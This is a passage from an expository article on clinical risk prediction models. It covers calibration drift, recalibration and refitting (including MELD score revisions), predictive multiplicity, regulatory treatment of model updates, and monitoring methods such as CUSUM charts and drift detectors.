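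But the results for 30-day mortality suggest that how people fit a model may matter more than whether they can read it. Davis included a regression with an L2 penalty, whose coefficients minimise

misfit to the data + λ × sum of the squared coefficients

The penalty makes the coefficients smaller, so the predictions change less when the mix of patients changes. This regression drifted about as little as the random forest, and it is as readable as an ordinary regression because it is still a list of coefficients. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) also compared seven methods for predicting these deaths. They built the models on admissions from 2006 and tested them on the following seven years. All this evidence comes from one health system, and it compares methods of fitting models, so it doesn't directly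 test a six-item card.

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that extra complexity in a model is a liability wherever the rules change over time, as they do in medicine and finance. He reviewed 15 fields and classed ten as unstable. The simple model did better in eight of those ten.

However, Lukas counts the model that lost less performance as the winner, even if the other was still more accurate. His own analysis of 68,546 stays in intensive care shows why this matters. He trained a regression with nine inputs and a neural network on data from 2008 to 2014, then tested whether they could predict deaths in later years:

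| c-statistic | 2008–2014 (training data) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

The network ranked patients better than the regression in both later periods, but Lukas counts this as a win for the regression because the network's c-statistic fell by 0.194. The network's figure of 0.954 comes from the patients it had trained on. A network that partly memorises its training patients will do worse on new ones even if nothing in the hospital has changed, so overfitting may explain much of the fall, instead of drift. To separate the two, Lukas would need the network's result on patients from 2008 to 2014 who were not in its training data.

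Other comparisons in the review are similarly doubtful. For predicting reoffending, a two-variable rule and COMPAS tied at 0.65, but Lukas counts this as a win for the simple rule. The loan data are better evidence. On loans from 2015 and 2016, a regression with eight inputs had a c-statistic of at least 0.694, compared with 0.681 for a complex neural network, so the simple model ranked later borrowers better.

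Lukas calls the review exploratory and acknowledges that it covers only fields where researchers had published tests under changed conditions. He argues that this bias works against his conclusion, because researchers are more likely to publish such tests of complex models when the results are favourable. That may be true, but editors also like surprising results, such as a simple score beating a neural network, and nobody knows which tendency is stronger. The review also relies mostly on c-statistics, which stayed steady in the heart surgery and kidney studies while calibration got worse.

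Studies that do compare calibration have mixed results. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* reviews several. In a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues, logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1 in later periods, while models built from many trees had slopes from 0.88 to 0.93. But Lynam and colleagues found slopes close to 1 for a neural network and one kind of tree ensemble, and 1.41 for a random forest. In a study of dialysis patients by Peng and colleagues, logistic regression had a slope of up to 1.57, which means its predictions were not extreme enough.

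A model with few inputs may still perform better at new hospitals than one with many. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of recent kidney models, concludes that using few inputs and adjusting the model locally matter more for performance at new hospitals than the type of algorithm. One of its examples is a random forest with only 20 inputs, which worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals. That model is not transparent, so a hospital might get most of this benefit from a black box with few inputs.

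These studies give no reason to check a model less often just because people can read it. A model with fewer inputs can be affected by fewer changes, such as a new scanner. But none of EuroSCORE's inputs measured how good heart surgery was in a given year, so removing some of them would not have kept it accurate.

### Predictions that change what happens

Using a model can change its accuracy, even if patients and medicine stay the same. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a QRISK2 score of 20%, so about 200 of them would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years without treatment. Because of these scores, their doctors prescribe statins, which prevent a quarter of the events, and 150 occur. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.75, so QRISK2 seems to overestimate risk, although its predictions were correct for untreated patients.

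Conversely, a model can appear to work well because it is doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to restrict it to patients with the best chance of surviving six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though they were the ones who benefited from it.

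The following numbers are invented, for 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival with radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Six-month survival without it | 60% | 20% |
| Survivors before the model, when everyone had radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Survivors after the model | 60 | 20 |

The model causes 20 extra deaths within six months, but its c-statistic rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. Anyone monitoring only the c-statistic would think the model was improving.

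A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But the staff might conclude that the model had overestimated survival all along. If they lowered its prediction to 20%, the prediction would be accurate again and would seem to confirm that these patients were not worth treating.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in the c-statistic indicates harm. Their results cover a simple case where the model adds one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

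| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the c-statistic rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the top row. Statins are closest to the bottom row, where a successful model becomes worse at ranking patients because treatment brings the high risks down towards the low ones. A hospital therefore can't interpret a change in accuracy without knowing how the model changed treatment.

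They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients. If it was calibrated before, 30% of the group had the event then, and if it is calibrated now, 30% still do. The same is true of every other group, so the model's effect on treatment has not changed how many events occur overall.

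Van Amsterdam and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call such a model useless for decision-making. A hospital can use a model to withdraw an ineffective treatment, which spares patients the side effects without changing survival. A model can also help plan beds and staff. Still, for a model meant to prevent the event it predicts, unchanged calibration is a bad sign.

Relying on a model can also keep a hospital from noticing that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. ECMO then improves enough that it could save more of these patients, but the hospital never finds out because none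 of them gets it, and their deaths seem to confirm the prediction.

Ordinary validation doesn't catch these problems because it tests whether predictions match outcomes, not whether using the predictions helps patients. *From algorithms to action* points out that the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models doesn't cover benefit to patients either. A randomised trial could test for that benefit by having some hospitals use a model while others continue as before, then comparing their patients' outcomes.

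Using a model can also change which outcomes a hospital records. Under the 2020 flow chart for 2HELPS2B, patients with a score of 0 come off the EEG after one hour. A hospital that follows the chart will miss many of their later silent seizures, so its records will make a score of 0 look safer than it is. To check the published risk of 3.1%, the hospital would have to keep some of these patients on the EEG longer than the chart recommends.

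## Recalibration and retraining: what must be checked again

When a model's predictions stop matching its patients' outcomes, its owners can change one number in the formula or replace the formula altogether. The larger the change, the fewer of the earlier checks still count. *Learning from drops*, a review of blood tests for cancer, runs through the usual options, from recalibration to redevelopment. In order of size:

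| Change | What still holds | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | The ranking of patients, the c-statistic on the same patients, the direction of every effect | Calibration, the range of predicted risks, who crosses each treatment threshold |
| New intercept and slope | The same, provided the slope is positive | The same |
| Re-estimated coefficients | The list of inputs, so a variable left out still has no effect | The direction and size of every effect, the ranking, and everything above |
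| New variables | Very little | Everything above, the source of the new data, and the patients who lack it |
| New kind of model | Nothing about the formula | Everything, including whether people can still read it |

All five changes also call for a new verification of the software, because a programmer can mistype even a single new intercept.

### Changing one or two numbers

By 2011, EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 7.6% when 2.8% of patients died. The simplest repair is to lower the intercept, the constant in the formula. On the log-odds scale, the two averages are

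ln(0.076 / 0.924) = −2.50

ln(0.028 / 0.972) = −3.55

so the intercept has to fall by about 1.05. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting 1.05 gives −2.44, which is a risk of about 8%.

This is an approximation, because the log-odds of an average risk are not the average of the patients' log-odds. Suppose that 90% of patients have a predicted risk of 4% and the other 10% have a risk of 40%, so the average is again 7.6%. Lowering the intercept by 1.05 brings the average down only to 3.2%. The intercept has to fall by about 1.20 to bring the average to 2.8%, and a predicted risk of 20% then becomes 7%. In practice, software finds the exact shift by fitting the intercept to the individual patients.

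The new intercept subtracts the same amount from every patient's log-odds, so the patients' ranking and the c-statistic stay the same. If age raised the predicted risk before, it still does. But a given threshold now corresponds to a higher risk under the old formula. If surgeons hold a special meeting about every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, they will now discuss only the patients whose old predicted risk was above 24%.

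A new slope also multiplies the log-odds, which spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) tested a model of death within six months of a brain injury on 822 new patients in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*. Its slope was 1.25, so its predictions were not extreme enough. After recalibration, a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 7% and one of 80% becomes about 87%. The order of the patients by predicted risk again stays the same.

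For a points score, either repair changes only the table of risks, so the items and points can stay. But adjusting the intercept and slope can't fix every error. The 2HELPS2B card predicts a 5% risk of seizures at a score of 0 and 27% at a score of 2, while the 2020 study observed 4% and 34%. An intercept and slope that match both observed figures would predict 64% at a score of 3, but 55% of patients with that score had seizures.

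Even a recalibration can affect some groups of patients more than others. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models that predict complications after surgery through ten years and almost 1.6 million operations on American veterans. Software recalibrated each model whenever its calibration worsened, which happened twice for deaths, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmissions. The updates sometimes narrowed the gaps in performance between Black and White patients or between women and men, sometimes widened them, and sometimes did neither. A recalibration can change these gaps even when it leaves the ranking of patients by risk the same. If everyone's predicted risk falls, the group with the most patients just above the alert threshold loses the most alerts.

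### Re-estimating the coefficients

A refit keeps the same inputs but re-estimates every coefficient. In another of Vergouwe and colleagues' examples, a model predicts whether a man's prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to harm him. Its developers built it on 409 patients from two clinics, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Vergouwe and colleagues then applied it to 278 men with cancers found by a screening programme, 49% of whom had indolent cancer.

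| | Original | New intercept | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.11 | 3.67 | 6.37 |
| Coefficient of the primary Gleason grade | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.37 |
| Coefficient of the secondary Gleason grade | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1.74 |
| c-statistic | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The Gleason grade describes how abnormal the cancer cells look under a microscope. In the original model, a higher primary grade lowered the predicted probability of indolent cancer, as a urologist would expect, but in the refit it raises that probability. A proof from 2003 that a higher primary grade never raises the predicted probability of indolent cancer would therefore not hold for the refit, and this change can't be detected from the c-statistic.

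The refitted model probably reflected some chance patterns in the data from those 278 men. When Vergouwe and colleagues corrected for this by resampling the data, the model's calibration slope was 0.86, so its predictions would be too extreme for new patients. The model with only its intercept updated had a slope of 1.01.

A similar reversal appears in *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*, which updated a model that predicts the success of fertility treatment. A male cause of infertility lowered the predicted chance of a birth in the original model but raised it after the refit. Both coefficients were small, so the reversal may be little more than noise, but a couple reading the two formulas would still draw opposite conclusions about how a male cause affects their chances.

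Developers have to rerun formal checks of direction and range after every refit, or rule out the wrong signs in advance.

### Choosing the smallest adequate update

Small samples favour small updates. An intercept is one number, and a few dozen events may estimate it tolerably well, whereas a refit of 15 coefficients on the same patients will fit a good deal of noise. Vergouwe and colleagues' procedure picks the smallest update that the data support. It compares the full refit with simpler versions, using a test that allows for the number of coefficients in each:

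1. Compare the refit with the original model. If the refit isn't significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with a version that has only a new intercept. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with a version that has a new intercept and slope. If the refit isn't significantly better, use that version. If it is, use the refit.

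For the prostate model, the refit was significantly better than the original (p < 0.001) but not significantly better than the original with a new intercept (p = 0.40), so the procedure stopped at the second step. A team that had made only the first comparison might have adopted the refit with the reversed grade. The order of the tests also limits unnecessary updates. In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure selected an update 5% to 8% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

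The procedure for choosing between the original model and a refit tests which one fits better, so it can still choose a strange formula. For the brain injury model, all three comparisons favoured the refit. One of that model's inputs is how the patient moves in response to a command or to pain. Patients who obey commands are in better condition than those who only reach towards the source of pain, and the original coefficients gave them lower odds of dying. In the refit, their odds of dying are about 1.5 times those of the patients who only reach towards the pain. A doctor therefore has to read the coefficients to see whether they make sense.

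Davis and colleagues chose their recalibrations using a related test from Davis's group, which also works for models without coefficients, such as random forests. In simulations, the test usually selected a new intercept when only the outcome rate had changed, and a refit when the link between inputs and outcomes had changed. On real hospital data, it sometimes selected a simpler update than later results would have justified, because the samples were small. A cautious test can therefore leave an error uncorrected until more patients have had the outcome.

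How often a team considers updating a model also affects how often it must repeat its checks. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, researchers applied the closed procedure to a lung transplant model every three months, 24 times in total. The procedure selected no change 12 times, a new intercept three times, a new intercept and slope four times, and a refit five times. Validating this model once would not have been enough, because someone would have had to repeat the checks of direction after each refit.

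### Adding a variable that only some patients have

QRISK's developers have refitted the formula every year and have also added new predictors, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update at an American emergency department and found that a new variable can harm patients who don't have a value for it (*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*).

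The original model was a logistic regression that predicted hospital admission from facts such as age, vital signs and mode of arrival. The paper then compared two updates, one refitted on the same inputs and one that also received any laboratory results available three hours after arrival. Each update listed the 20% of patients at highest risk.

| | Refit on the same inputs | Refit with laboratory results |
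|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| Admitted patients on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Admitted patients without laboratory results on the list | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The second update did better on the usual measures, but it dropped most of the untested patients who needed a bed. At a second hospital, the share of these patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

Most of the loss at the first hospital came from a variable that records whether a patient has any test results. Doctors order tests for people who look ill, so the model learned, correctly, that untested patients are at lower risk on average. Of the visits without results, 22.7% ended in admission. The first update had predicted 33.9% for these visits and the second predicted 26.7%, so the second was better calibrated for them. These patients still dropped down the list, because the second update was no better at distinguishing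 the sick ones from the rest.

To fix this, Siddappa and colleagues gave untested patients the same share of the list as under the first update. This brought their figure back to 18.7% and lowered the overall figure by only 0.3 percentage points. The benefit was uneven. The list included 11.7% of untested Black patients who were admitted, compared with 14.2% before the laboratory results were added.

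The largest change is a switch to a new kind of model. Davis and colleagues mention that the American College of Surgeons recently moved its public surgical risk calculator to a new learning algorithm. After such a change, a proof about the old formula does not apply to the new one, even if the web page and the questions look the same.

### Equal accuracy and different predictions

Two models can be equally accurate and make their mistakes on different people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. So if a hospital refits a score and its c-statistic and calibration don't change, the refit may still have changed which patients get wrong predictions.

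*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no inputs. Four linear rules each get 75 cases right, and no linear rule does better. Any two of the four disagree on 50 cases, and there is no case on which all four agree.

They also measured the effect on the Broward County records that journalists had used to investigate COMPAS. They found the most accurate linear classifier, then searched for other linear classifiers that were nearly as accurate. One that was only 1% less accurate gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, some classifier within that margin reversed the prediction. A person could have read the coefficients of any of these classifiers.

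There is a limit to how much two such models can disagree. When one predicts an arrest and the other does not, one of them must be wrong. The share of people on whom they differ therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates:

largest disagreement ≤ 2 × error of the best model + difference in error

If the best model is wrong for 5% of people and another is wrong for 6%, they disagree on at most 11%. At error rates of 30% and 31%, the limit is 61%, which is too high to be much use. Models of reoffending and of many medical outcomes have error rates closer to the second pair.

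Models that give the same yes-or-no answers can also disagree about risk. In a synthetic example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models classify every case identically, but one puts the risk for a particular case at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40.0%. A patient deciding whether to have an operation would care about that difference.

For models that rank patients, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a direct measure of how much an update preserves. It uses pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not:

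compatibility = pairs that both models rank correctly / pairs that the old model ranks correctly

In Siddappa and colleagues' study, refitting the admission model on the same inputs misordered 4.0% of the pairs of untested patients that the old model had ranked correctly, and corrected 11.1% of the pairs it had ranked incorrectly. Compatibility measures only how many correctly ranked pairs stay correct, so an exact copy of the old model would have perfect compatibility without correcting any errors. A team should therefore report both percentages.

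A hospital with a points score can list every change. For a card with six yes-or-no items, it can run the old and new versions on all 64 combinations, mark those where the recommended treatment differs, and count how many recent patients fall into each. This takes a few minutes on a computer. Doctors can then see which patients would get a different recommendation under the new card, though not which version is right.

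### Update opacity

Doctors who use a model for years learn when to rely on it, but a refit can make that experience misleading. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where an expert who inspects the system can't say why the answer changed.

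He argues that the usual remedies for black boxes do not solve the problem. Software that explains a model's output describes only the current version, so it can't show the doctor what changed. A validation study may show that the new version is better on average, but the doctor has to decide about one patient, for whom the old version may have been right. He also cites experiments in which people and software together performed worse after an update until the users adjusted to the new version. Hospitals that update separately create the same problem across sites, because a doctor who works at two of them may get different answers on the same day.

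One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and that doctors often follow revised guidelines without knowing why the guidelines changed. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions, and that one software update can affect far more decisions than one expert. The first reply is stronger against a neural network than against a guideline. Neither can answer questions, but the committee that writes a guideline usually publishes its reasons.

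Hatherley thinks interpretable models could eliminate update opacity. This is nearly right for individual scores. If a new 2HELPS2B card gave two points for a prior seizure instead of one, the doctor could see at once why a patient's total had risen from 2 to 3, so the update would not be opaque by Hatherley's definition.

The new card would not show why the prior seizure now counts for more. The patients may have changed, the hospital may have started recording old seizures more carefully, or the algorithm may have chosen one of several equally good cards. The reversed Gleason grade is as easy to read as the original but much harder to explain. In Siddappa and colleagues' study, an untested patient could drop off the ranked list because tested patients had moved up, and that patient's own score would not show this. A readable formula also doesn't help doctors who don't know it has been updated,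 so the screen should at least show the version and the date of the last change.

### Three versions of the MELD score

The American system for allocating donated livers shows what repeated updates of a readable formula involve. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, estimates the risk of dying within 90 days. In 2002 it replaced an older score that depended partly on doctors' judgments of symptoms, as *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* recounts. It uses three blood tests:

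MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin reflects how well the liver clears waste, INR how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine how well the kidneys work. Scores run from 6 to 40. Software ranks patients by the score, together with factors such as blood group and distance, so for most patients nobody reviews the number before it affects their place in the queue. (Doctors can request an exception for patients whose risk the formula misses, such as some people with liver cancer.)

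Researchers disagree about how much MELD's accuracy has declined. Among 120,156 patients who joined the waiting list between 2002 and 2016, *The decreasing predictive power of MELD* (2019) reported that the c-statistic for new patients fell from 0.80 in 2002 to 0.70 in 2015, while *Liver Transplantation as a Cornerstone Treatment for Acute-On-Chronic Liver Failure* gives its figure for 2016 as 0.71. Kwong, Mannalithara and Kim (2019) replied that these values conflict with earlier estimates. For example, *Revision of MELD to Include Serum Albumin Improves Prediction of Mortality* found a c-statistic of 0.896 for the same formula. Different studies include different patients, so their values should not be combined into one trend. The decline within a single study is harder to dismiss, and changes in the causes of liver disease could plausibly explain it.

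Deaths on the waiting list also fell in those years. *Declining predictive performance of the MELD* (Mahmud and Goldberg, 2019) suggests that transplant centres had begun using other tools to decide which patients were most urgent. If so, the centres were partly making up for the formula's declining accuracy.

The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national allocation rules, has approved two revisions of MELD. It approved the first, MELD-Na, in 2014 and introduced it in January 2016. MELD-Na added sodium, because a low level signals a higher risk of death. Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues developed the second, MELD 3.0, on more recent patients, adding albumin and sex and re-estimating the other coefficients (*MELD 3.0*, 2021). The public could comment from January to March 2022. The board approved the change on 27 June 2022 (OPTN, *Improving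 Liver Allocation*, 2022), and it took effect on 13 July 2023 (HRSA, *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect*, 2023). For the four weeks before that, OPTN planned to let hospitals enter the new data but not to use them for allocation.

MELD 3.0 discriminated slightly better than MELD-Na. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* gives c-statistics of 0.869 for MELD 3.0 and 0.862 for MELD-Na on patients from 2016 to 2018, a difference of seven more correctly ranked pairs in every 1,000. These data were at least four and a half years old when MELD 3.0 came into use.

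The stronger reason for the change was fairness to women. They tend to have less muscle and therefore less creatinine, so the older formulas could make their kidneys look healthier than they were. MELD 3.0 gives women an extra 1.33 points. *Meld 3.0 for Liver Allocation* (Kwong, Weaver and colleagues, 2022) simulated the new rule before its adoption and predicted that it would equalize transplant rates between the sexes, with no difference in survival.

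A patient with bilirubin of 3.0, INR of 1.5, creatinine of 1.0, sodium of 130 and albumin of 2.8, in the usual American units, has an original MELD score of 15 and a MELD-Na score of 21. The MELD 3.0 score is 20 if the patient is a man and 21 if the patient is a woman. Anyone with the formulas can trace each difference to the term that causes it, which is as much as Hatherley could ask of an update.

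But the revision also broke a property that its predecessor had. In MELD-Na, each unit by which sodium falls below 137 (down to a floor of 125) adds

1.32 − 0.033 × MELD

This is positive for every MELD below 40, the maximum, so lower sodium never lowers a patient's final score. In MELD 3.0, the corresponding amount is

0.82 − 0.24 × ln(bilirubin)

which turns negative once bilirubin exceeds about 30. For a patient with bilirubin of 40, a fall in sodium from 137 to 125 lowers the score by about 0.8 points. Few patients have such high levels and the effect is small, but a hospital that had proved in 2016 that lower sodium never reduces a patient's priority could not have carried the proof over to 2023.

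### How regulators treat changes

MELD changes by a vote after public comment. But a company that sells a risk calculator as a medical device in the United States normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in what the device is for.

Since December 2022, federal law has offered a way to get some changes approved in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with its device, and once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new submission each time. The agency's guidance for AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, became final in December 2024, and the FDA reissued it in August 2025. It asks for:

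- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing its performance and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests control those risks

A plan for a heart surgery score might allow a new intercept once a year if the company has data on at least 350 recent deaths to fit it and the observed-to-expected ratio on separate patients is then between 0.9 and 1.1. Under the plan, the company could not release an update that failed this test. To add a variable the plan did not mention, the company would have to apply the ordinary rule and probably make a new submission. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, and the company can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

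The EU's rules on changing a medical device depend on which law it was certified under. Devices certified under the old directives can stay on the market for a transitional period only if their makers do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. Official guidance usually treats correcting a software error as a minor change, but changing an algorithm can count as significant, in which case the device needs certification under the newer Medical Device Regulation. Makers already certified under that regulation must tell the independent body that certified them about substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices. For higher-risk devices whose design that body has examined, they also need its approval for changes that could affect safety and performance.

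Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified and documented from the start do not count, which resembles the American plan. A points score that experts wrote by hand may fall outside the Act, which does not cover systems that only carry out rules defined by people.

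An update that changes little of a formula may still count as significant under these legal tests. Changing only the intercept is the smallest update, but in the EuroSCORE example it would lower a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 8%. If a hospital offered a less invasive operation to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, that patient would no longer qualify, and a regulator could reasonably call the change significant.

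## Monitoring a model in place of reviewing each output

A model gets repaired only after someone notices that it is wrong. Doctors who review individual predictions sometimes notice, so a hospital that stops these reviews needs another way to detect errors, which many hospitals lack. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, the usual practice assumes that people can keep using a model "ad infinitum" once it has been produced and verified. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, list the lack of monitoring plans as one reason most cancer models never reach patients.

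### From the log to the person who acts

Monitoring begins with a log. For each prediction, the software should record:

- the date, the ward and the version of the model
- the inputs, both as they stood in the patient's record and as the formula received them
- any missing values, and what the software put in their place
- the predicted risk, and whether it set off an alert
- the treatment that followed
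- the outcome, once it is known

Recording the inputs twice could have exposed the QRISK2 fault, in which a diagnosis in the patient's record might never reach the formula.

The log also has to cover patients who did not set off an alert, because the number of alerts means little without the number of patients. Davis and colleagues report that a widely used sepsis model produced 43% more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the alert rate more than doubled. Both figures can be right if there were fewer patients in hospital.

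Switching a model off, as that hospital did, requires someone with the authority to do so. An analyst can draw the charts, but a named doctor should decide what they mean for patients. The two should agree in advance on how large an error would make them pause the model, so that they aren't arguing about the limit while it is still in use.

### What each kind of check can see

Input checks need no outcomes, so they can run every day. A range check catches a body mass index of 250. A check for missing values catches the day when cholesterol results stop arriving because the laboratory has renamed a code. A third kind measures how far the mix of patients has moved. Banks often use the population stability index for this:

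index = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

In the earlier example, a surgical model stays accurate when the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%. The index for this change is 0.42, and by a common rule of thumb anything above 0.25 is a large shift, so the input check triggers an alarm even though the model is still accurate. When better surgery makes the same model wrong, the index stays at zero and the check triggers no alarm.

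Checking inputs one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine, according to Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the manual for a monitoring program. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are over 75 and half have diabetes. If diabetes used to be equally common at all ages and now occurs only in the older half, neither share has changed, but the patients are quite different.

*WHEN DRIFT DETECTORS CRY WOLF*, a 2026 workshop paper, warns that false alarms add up even at small error rates when software repeatedly tests many inputs. Testing 20 inputs every week at the 1% level gives about ten false alarms a year, compared with about three for the six items of 2HELPS2B. A stricter level reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drift.

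Output checks track the average predicted risk and the share of patients who trigger an alert. They condense all the inputs, weighted as the model weights them, into one or two numbers. But they can only detect a change. If the QRISK2 codes were missing from the first day, a chart of average scores would have been flat for seven years. Comparing practices that used SystmOne with practices that used other software would have been more likely to find the fault.

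The only way to check whether the predicted risks are right is to compare them with patients' outcomes. The observed-to-expected ratio needs the fewest events, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, as they did for 2HELPS2B in 2017. A calibration curve reveals these errors by separating patients by predicted risk, and ratios for subgroups show whether the predictions are wrong for one kind of patient, but both methods need more data.

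| Check | The mix of patients changes | The risk changes for the same kind of patient | A diagnosis code stops arriving | Result available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Usually seen | Not seen | Usually seen | Same day |
| Average risk and alert rate | Usually seen | Not seen | Seen if it affects enough patients | Same day |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Seen only if it makes predictions wrong | Seen, unless errors cancel | Seen only if it makes predictions wrong | After the outcomes |
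| Calibration curve and subgroup ratios | Seen only if it makes predictions wrong | Seen, with enough events | Seen only if it makes predictions wrong | After the outcomes |

### Cumulative sum charts

A hospital that calculates a separate ratio for each quarter may overlook a small error that persists, because no single quarter looks alarming. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from one patient to the next. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s, and surgeons use a version that allows for each patient's predicted risk, p. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, it works as follows:

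1. Start with a total of zero.
2. If a patient dies, add ln(2 / (1 + p)). If the patient survives, add ln(1 / (1 + p)), which is negative.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total passes a fixed limit, raise an alarm.

Each amount measures how much better the outcome fits double the predicted odds of death than the predicted odds themselves. For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, a death adds 0.60 and survival subtracts 0.10. At a predicted risk of 50%, a death adds only 0.29 because it is less surprising.

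Suppose every patient has a predicted risk of 10% and the chart's limit is 4. If the odds double, the true risk becomes 18%, and the chart raises an alarm after about 110 patients on average. If nothing is wrong, it raises a false alarm about once every 2,500 patients. A higher limit delays both kinds of alarm. The hospital needs a second chart, for halved odds, to detect whether a model has begun to overestimate risk, as EuroSCORE did.

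This version assumes that the model was well calibrated at the start. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, designed a version that estimates the starting calibration from an initial group of patients. After each new patient, it simulates many series of outcomes in which nothing has changed, and adjusts the limit so that only a planned share of these series would have raised an alarm by then. In their tests, the planned share was 10% over the whole monitoring period, but the real share was higher when the initial group was small.

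### Davis and colleagues' drift detector

A CUSUM chart tells a hospital that something has changed but not which patients it should use to repair the model. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, built a detector that does both. It has five steps:

1. The software keeps a calibration curve that converts each predicted risk into a current estimate of the true risk. At first the two are about equal.
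2. After each outcome, it moves the curve slightly towards what happened. In the simplest form of this method, if the curve gives a patient a 20% risk, an event pushes the curve up four times as far as the absence of an event pushes it down. A routine called Adam regulates the size of the steps.
3. For each prediction, it records the distance from the curve. If the model predicts 20% and the curve gives 14%, the error is six percentage points.
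4. A second routine, Adwin (short for adaptive windowing), holds the recent errors in a window and compares the older part with the newer part, trying different places to divide them. If the newer errors are larger on average by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm. It ignores improvements.
5. It then drops the older part and hands over the newer patients as data for the update.

The detector found calibration drift accurately in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, most of the patients it selected had arrived after the drift began. Researchers can't measure its accuracy as exactly on hospital records, because they don't know when real drift started.

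Davis and colleagues later ran it on ten years of operations on veterans, where it prompted the 12 recalibrations described earlier. It monitored the population as a whole, which hid some differences between groups. The pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men but stayed stable for women. Its accuracy fell further for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates improved accuracy for both groups without closing the gap.

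A separate detector for each group would be an obvious improvement, but it would have too few deaths to analyze. Across the entire veterans' system, women had about 3,700 operations a quarter and a death rate below 1%, so fewer than 37 died in a typical quarter.

### How long an error takes to find

Suppose a model predicts 50 events a quarter and the true number falls to 40, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.8. If the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a test at the 5% level, it has to wait until the expected events reach about

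((1.96 + 0.84 × √r) / (1 − r))²

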